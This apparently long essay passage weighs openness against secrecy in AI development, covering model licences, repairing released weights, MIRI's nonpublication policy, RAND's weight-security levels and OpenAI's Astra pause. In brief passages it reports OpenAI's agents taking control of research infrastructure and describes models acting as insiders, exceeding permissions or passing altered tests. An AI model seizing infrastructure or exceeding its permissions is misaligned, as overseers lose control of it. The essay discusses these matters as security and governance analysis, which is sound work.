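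In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so that users have permission whichever of these turn out to apply. It helps developers who want to give their work away, but not those who want to restrict its use, because a developer can't enforce a right that doesn't exist.

A developer can also treat the terms of use as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online and a rival company that never accepted the terms trains its own model on them, the contract doesn't bind the rival. Even when someone has accepted the terms, the developer must discover the violation, identify the person and sue in a court that has jurisdiction over them.

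By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. People were using open image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which nearly all the licences prohibited, but it was San Francisco's city attorney who sued the owners of websites that did this. Meta did send legal notices to get unofficial copies of its Llama model taken down, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

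Developers of closed models can enforce their terms more simply, by banning accounts. When a political group used OpenAI's model to imitate a US presidential candidate, OpenAI banned the account of the developer who had built the imitation. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because companies also write terms that suppress competition and discourage safety research. A law would at least apply to people who never accepted a licence, although the authorities would still have to find anyone who broke it.

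### Terms that disappear along the way

Restrictions work even less well if people don't pass them on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that load popular models from Hugging Face, then compared each program's licences with the model's. They found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 cases, or 35.5%. In 109,214 of these, a program under a permissive licence used a model whose licence had AI-specific conditions. Only 0.4% of the programs that used such models kept that type of licence.

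The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they used the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific terms, the figure fell to 3.2%. Their own rules are probably better suited to AI, but they may count some harmless cases. For example, a program may contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so users can still find the original terms there. The study is therefore good evidence that programmers pay little attention to AI licences, but weaker evidence that a third of these uses are illegal. The researchers estimated that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their program.

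Developers often neglect even the simple conditions of permissive licences. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled as permissively licensed and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the programs on GitHub. Large organisations did no better, as only 7 of their 462 models and datasets had a complete set of documents. Even when programs used a model with complete documents, only 121 of 2,104 uses (5.75%) preserved its copyright notice.

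A missing notice mainly creates legal risk for honest users, because permission that depends on keeping the notice may not cover someone who leaves it out. It won't make a model dangerous. Courts enforce such conditions for ordinary software, and in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for violations of the GPL. But if so few programmers copy a line of text, which takes almost no effort, a developer can hardly expect a long list of forbidden uses to reach everyone who ends up with the model, and people who intend to do harm would ignore the list anyway.

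### Repairing copies that other people hold

When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, every ChatGPT user had the previous version back within days. A developer that has released a model's weights can only publish a better version and ask people to install it. If people have downloaded 100,000 copies of a faulty model and replace 95% of them within a month, 5,000 faulty copies remain, and anyone who finds the fault useful will keep their copy. Companies that have trained the faulty model further on their own data may also have to repeat that work on the new version.

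A participant in the Thousand Brains discussion said this had happened to him on a small scale. In 2013 he co-founded a modification for the video game *Arma 3* and released it under the AGPL. More than a hundred groups ran their own versions for thousands of players, and some eventually made changes that spoiled the game. He had no authority over them, so he released his corrections in the same updates as new features, which the groups wanted because they were competing for players. Most accepted the corrections, but a minority refused.

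His method was clever, and a developer of open models could try combining safety repairs with better performance in the same way. But the copyleft licence did not help him, because it required the groups to share their changes but did not require them to adopt his. A minority that refuses an update to a game does little damage. Another participant objected that the comparison was not serious for a technology that might radically change the world.

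Open release makes some repairs easier. A hospital that depends on an open model can correct a fault without waiting for the developer, and can keep using a version it has tested if a new one is worse. But outsiders can use the same method, further training, to remove a safeguard. Henderson and Lemley note that nobody can reliably prevent harmful changes to weights once they are public.

Developers of open models therefore have a reason to borrow from the design-first approach and build in some protection before release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests one such method, removing text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it. Every copy then lacks the knowledge, so attackers have to teach it to the model instead of merely switching off a refusal. Like the removable modules described earlier, this makes misuse harder but not impossible. If developers overlook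 something, they can't remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

### How much time does closed development buy?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the leading models by about four months. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability in its newest model, there may be about four months to prepare before people can download a model of similar general ability. The lag is an average, so open models could gain that particular ability in less time or more.

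Developers and governments could use those months to repair vulnerable software or strengthen other defences. The lag isn't long compared with the time recent corrections have taken, since OpenAI needed about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing before and during the Hugging Face attack. The lag also helps only if the makers of open models learn from the faults that closed developers find, and closed developers may not publish the details. A plan that assumes high-risk AI will stay closed can fail while researchers are still working on it, as the British Safeguarded AI programme found.

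Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare some of the technical documents required of other developers. inno³'s *Open source and AI what are we really talking about* explains that a model qualifies if its weights are public and it has a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, change and distribute it. Its developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they release the weights.

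### Publishing parts and publishing the core algorithm

A project built from correctable parts can publish some of them and keep others private. The designers of the water tank in the earlier example could publish the small program that checks the AI's requests, along with its proof, without publishing the AI. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in the safeguard, and nobody would gain a more powerful system. Attackers could study the safeguard too, but developers should assume they can do that even if it isn't published.

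It may be harder to divide a core algorithm in this way. If the designers prove that a procedure for forming beliefs and choosing actions is safe, other people need to see the procedure to check the proof, and they may learn from it how to build a powerful AI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes the danger with two imaginary researchers. Dr Good wants to spend years making sure that an AI behaves safely, while Dr Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr Amoral's work is faster and easier, so Dr Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers join the careful team. If Dr Good publishes the basic principles before the safety work is complete, Dr Amoral no longer needs those researchers.

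How dangerous this is depends on what else Dr Amoral needs. The algorithm for training a GPT is public, but a leading model still costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so relatively few organisations can misuse it on that scale. A more efficient core algorithm would remove much of this protection. Clay sees it as an advantage that Monty doesn't need prohibitive computing power, because more people can study and use it. If Monty became as capable as its developers hope, more people could also rebuild it carelessly.

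The designers could show the algorithm to a limited group of outside reviewers before deciding whether to publish it. In the earlier calculation, 300 reviewers would give the same 95% chance of finding the fault, without 3,000 owners. Hibbard and Goertzel would ask who chose the reviewers, and a small group is easier to pressure or mislead than the public. But the designers could correct a mistake the reviewers found, or abandon the design, before anyone else had a copy.

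## What must be kept secret, and can it be?

Designers who show an unpublished algorithm to a few reviewers need to keep it from everyone else. Developers who rely on correction also have secrets to protect, because they cannot repair a model that someone has stolen. But a design-first project mostly has to protect ideas, which are much harder to guard than the weights in which today's laboratories have most of their investment.

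### Yudkowsky's six requirements

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI published in 2022, lists six requirements:

- The people who control the project, legally and in practice, are trustworthy.
- The project can keep its discoveries within a trusted group (research closure).
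- Its operational security can stop intelligence agencies from taking the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- Its leaders and staff have a credible commitment to the common good.
- Someone with technical control can invent new ways to align an AGI, and everyone expects this to be very difficult.
- It has the money, staff and computers to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

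Yudkowsky graded performance on each requirement, and did not think any existing project was good enough.

| Grade | Research closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff can avoid publishing a discovery, at some cost to themselves | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group keeps its work to itself, with the leaders' approval | The project encrypts its files, and the closed group signs confidentiality agreements |
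| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | Major governments cannot quietly steal the work without unusual effort |
| Excellent | No description given | Military-grade security |

He wanted this much secrecy because he expected that, for at least a year, the project would have a working AGI but would not yet know how to use it safely to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought a leak to several governments would probably be fatal too, since each would fear the others and at least one would misjudge the danger.

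Leaked ideas could be nearly as harmful. Yudkowsky guessed that a rival who knew the key ideas could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. If the careful project needed 1,000 person-years, a rival with 100 researchers could finish in about one year, before the careful project made its own system safe.

This argument depends on a few ideas giving a rival most of what it needs. That is more likely to be true of the efficient core algorithm that a design-first project hopes to find than of today's models, which are expensive to train. The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually, because no single leak would give a rival a decisive advantage.

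### MIRI's policy of not publishing

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely post their papers online before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

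Nate Soares, who wrote the update, explained the policy by comparing two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. If the area of a square is between 3.9 and 4.1 square metres, for example, each side is between about 1.97 and 2.03 metres. The method shows how large an error could be but doesn't make computers faster, so a similar discovery about AI safety would be harmless to publish. His other example, probability theory, cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and thought it might take a long time to find out.

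He also found that researchers avoided some promising ideas because they worried where those ideas might lead if published. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much, since most of MIRI's ideas were still half-formed. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. He acknowledged that the policy had a real drawback, since it would make it harder to work with outside researchers who shared MIRI's interests.

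Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project was an attempt to find a practical basis for safe AI without the usual methods of training neural networks. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because ambitious research often fails. But it kept outsiders from helping to work out which of the three explanations was right, and another group could now repeat the same mistake. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic said the public could not easily assess MIRI because it withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had other reasons for not publishing full lists of its work, such as keeping the freedom to try unusual projects. The employee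 thought MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it produced "(essentially) nothing".

### Ideas, code and weights

Weights are easier to guard than ideas mainly because they take up so much space. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills

1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 terabytes

A byte has eight bits, so this is 16.8 trillion bits. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 168,000 seconds, or about 47 hours. The sizes given below for the idea and the code are only illustrations.

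| What a thief takes | Size | Time to send | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A core algorithm, described on a few pages | 10 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | Programmers, training data and computers for training |
| The code for training a model | 50 megabytes | 4 seconds | Training data and computers for training |
| The weights | 2.1 terabytes | 47 hours | Computers to run the model |

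A limit on outgoing data can therefore protect weights. If the machines that store the model can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, stealing all 2.1 terabytes would take nearly six years, and by then the model would be obsolete. The limit would not protect the few pages, which would fit within one day's allowance 100,000 times over.

Such a limit is harder to set for a popular service. A company that sends customers a billion 2,000-character answers a day already sends about 2 terabytes of text daily. It needs separate limits for the machines that hold the weights, or some other way to tell answers from stolen data.

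A report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) concentrates on weights partly for this reason. It notes that a model's architecture, its structure before training, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Researchers also need to know the architecture to improve it, and engineers need to know it to make it run efficiently, but hardly anyone needs to copy the weights, even if thousands of people use the model.

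For an idea, the number of people who know it matters more than the speed of the network. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. If ten people know it, the chance of a leak within a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If 200 people know the secret, the chance of a leak is 87%. Even with ten people, it reaches about 40% after five years. A design-first project therefore needs a small team and a short secret period, but its work may be hard enough to need many people and many years. Confidentiality agreements help only partly, since a researcher who joins a rival cannot forget what they have learned.

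### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in governments, and defined five levels of protection for weights.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
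| SL4 | Most standard operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks |
| SL5 | The same institutions when the theft is one of their top priorities |

A developer can reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and standard security products. At SL2 it also keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level. At SL3 authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. The developer also has two independent layers of security in case one fails.

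These levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND recognised that developers must also protect code and architecture, and stop people from altering a model, but it did not study those problems. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

### How secure are the laboratories now?

*Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some may have begun on SL4. The speaker presented this as a personal estimate, not a public statement by the companies. If it is right, the laboratories can resist many criminals but not a determined government.

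*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more pessimistic, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The public has little way to check this, because successful spies leave few signs and a company that finds them may not announce it.

Governments could help AI developers protect their secrets, but governments also lose secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's view that developers may be unable to stop theft by a determined state without government help. RAND also cites press reports from 2017 about serious leaks from the NSA and the CIA. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that companies can adopt, and that the companies' security teams want better protection but try not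 to slow development.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development after tests of its model Astra could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. A model with such abilities could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It later decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

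According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, this affected a "significant number" of tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. The company had restarted its largest paused training run four days earlier but was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI said that raising its security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

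The pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept delays for security. It also means OpenAI had been working on Astra under weaker controls than it now thought necessary. Neither announcement gives a RAND level, so outsiders can't easily tell which attackers the new controls would stop.

Many of these controls also protect the outside world from the model. RAND's levels describe human attackers, but a model that can break into well-protected systems may act like a dangerous insider. OpenAI's agents had already gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure in July. Isolated test environments and limits on network access can help against both a thief and an agent that exceeds its permissions. Developers who expect to correct their models therefore need strong security as much as Yudkowsky's project does.

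### What secrecy costs

A secret project has fewer people to find its mistakes. If each person who studies a design has a 1% chance of noticing a certain fault, ten insiders together have about a 10% chance, compared with 95% for 300 outside reviewers. But each additional reviewer might also leak the design. A project can reduce this trade-off, but not eliminate it, by choosing reviewers who are unusually good at finding faults and keeping secrets. However, the people it trusts most may share its assumptions.

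This is a particular problem for a design-first project, because its proof is only as good as the specification. A team that kept everything secret would have to find gaps like the missing rule in IronFleet's specification without outside help, and it might be able to run the system only once.

Secrecy also gives more power to the people who know the secret. Yudkowsky's standard for adequate command requires a board that will not object if the technical leaders prepare to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tries to release the AI. That could prevent a disastrous release, but it would also let a few engineers overrule the people legally responsible for the project. He also thought that creating a new project with an adequate understanding of alignment "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he did not completely rule out Paul Christiano.

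Yudkowsky recognised the danger of concentrated power. He expected whoever controlled the first safe AGI to hold a veto over every later use of such technology, and he feared that a bad decision could permanently deny rights to most future minds. He therefore insisted on trustworthy leaders. Hibbard and Goertzel would reply that outsiders cannot judge whether leaders are trustworthy if those leaders keep their most important decisions secret.

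Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to limit the leaders' power within a secret project if the American government takes direct control of AGI development. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block a new training run or refuse to give a system wider permissions. The team that estimated risks would be separate from the team responsible for reducing them. Staff could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it.

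She also wants a fast channel for emergencies, modelled on one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when the staff who investigated an alert let the test continue. These arrangements would give a secret project more internal criticism, but the government would still choose the critics and could replace them.

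### Arrangements between open and secret

Developers can share some of their work without publishing all of it. MIRI's 2018 policy allowed it to share results with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams. OpenAI said it would let government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra, and would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work. These controls matter because a developer's secrets are only as safe as the least secure organisation that holds them. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if a tightly closed project merges with a looser one, the combined project is only as closed as the looser one.

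Staged access lets more people use a model while the developer keeps the weights. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue, once it was confident that the model would help them without making misuse too easy. Meanwhile, other users would get a version with tighter restrictions, and OpenAI warned that these might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

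In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software and account checks are meant to catch much of what the model fails to refuse. These protections all depend on the weights staying secret, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the software or account checks and train it to stop refusing.

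Developers can also publish safety methods while keeping their models private. A method that limits errors, like interval arithmetic, gives a careless rival little help in building a stronger AI. Other methods are harder to classify, because a tool for understanding how a network works may also help people train a better one. With these, a developer can wait, as Soares suggested, or show the method to a small group first. MIRI held back *Six Dimensions* for about four and a half years. In a comment under Yudkowsky's document, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the staff had failed to produce a revision they liked and had come to think more candid discussion would help.

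### Protecting the repair itself

Security also has to stop people from changing a system without permission. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), use an American government definition of information security that includes protection from modification. They explain that this is difficult because an AI project depends on so much software and hardware from other suppliers. The Linux kernel alone, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code.

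The correctable-parts approach needs this protection because a repair is only as reliable as the tests and software it depends on. If someone alters a test so that a faulty model passes, developers will believe they have fixed the fault. If someone alters an update meant for 100,000 cars, the system that distributes repairs will send the altered version to all of them. A corrupted shared component can affect every module that uses it, including the one meant to detect the problem.

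Separate parts make it easier to restrict access, because engineers who maintain the braking module don't need permission to change the planner. But if the parts come from 80 suppliers, the project has to check all of them. A design-first project has fewer parts to check if its core algorithm is small, but it still relies on a shared proof checker. If someone corrupts the checker, every proof it has accepted comes into doubt. The project can publish the checker and let outsiders compare copies, even if the algorithm stays secret.

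One defence is to require several people to approve each change. Suppose that 3 of a company's 100 engineers secretly work for someone else. If one engineer chosen at random approves each update, the chance that the approver is one of the three is 3%. If two must approve, the chance that both are is

3/100 × 2/99 ≈ 0.06%

A commenter under Ladish and Heim's essay recommends requiring more approvers for an update than the largest number of infiltrators the company expects. If the company expects at most three infiltrators and requires four approvals, the three cannot pass a bad update by themselves. The commenter also warns that infrastructure this secure would be very expensive, and honest engineers would have to wait for the extra approvals before releasing an urgent repair.

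Developers can detect later changes to a model's weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one weight among a trillion will almost certainly change the string. An auditor who tests a model can record its hash, and the developer can later show that the released model has the same hash without giving the auditor a copy of the weights.

The hash cannot show that the model was sound to begin with. If someone corrupted the training data, the auditor would record the hash of a corrupted model, and every later check would match. To look for that kind of fault, the auditor needs access to the weights and training data, as the successful teams had in Anthropic's experiment on finding a model's hidden objective. The auditor can work on the developer's guarded machines, so the weights never have to leave the building.
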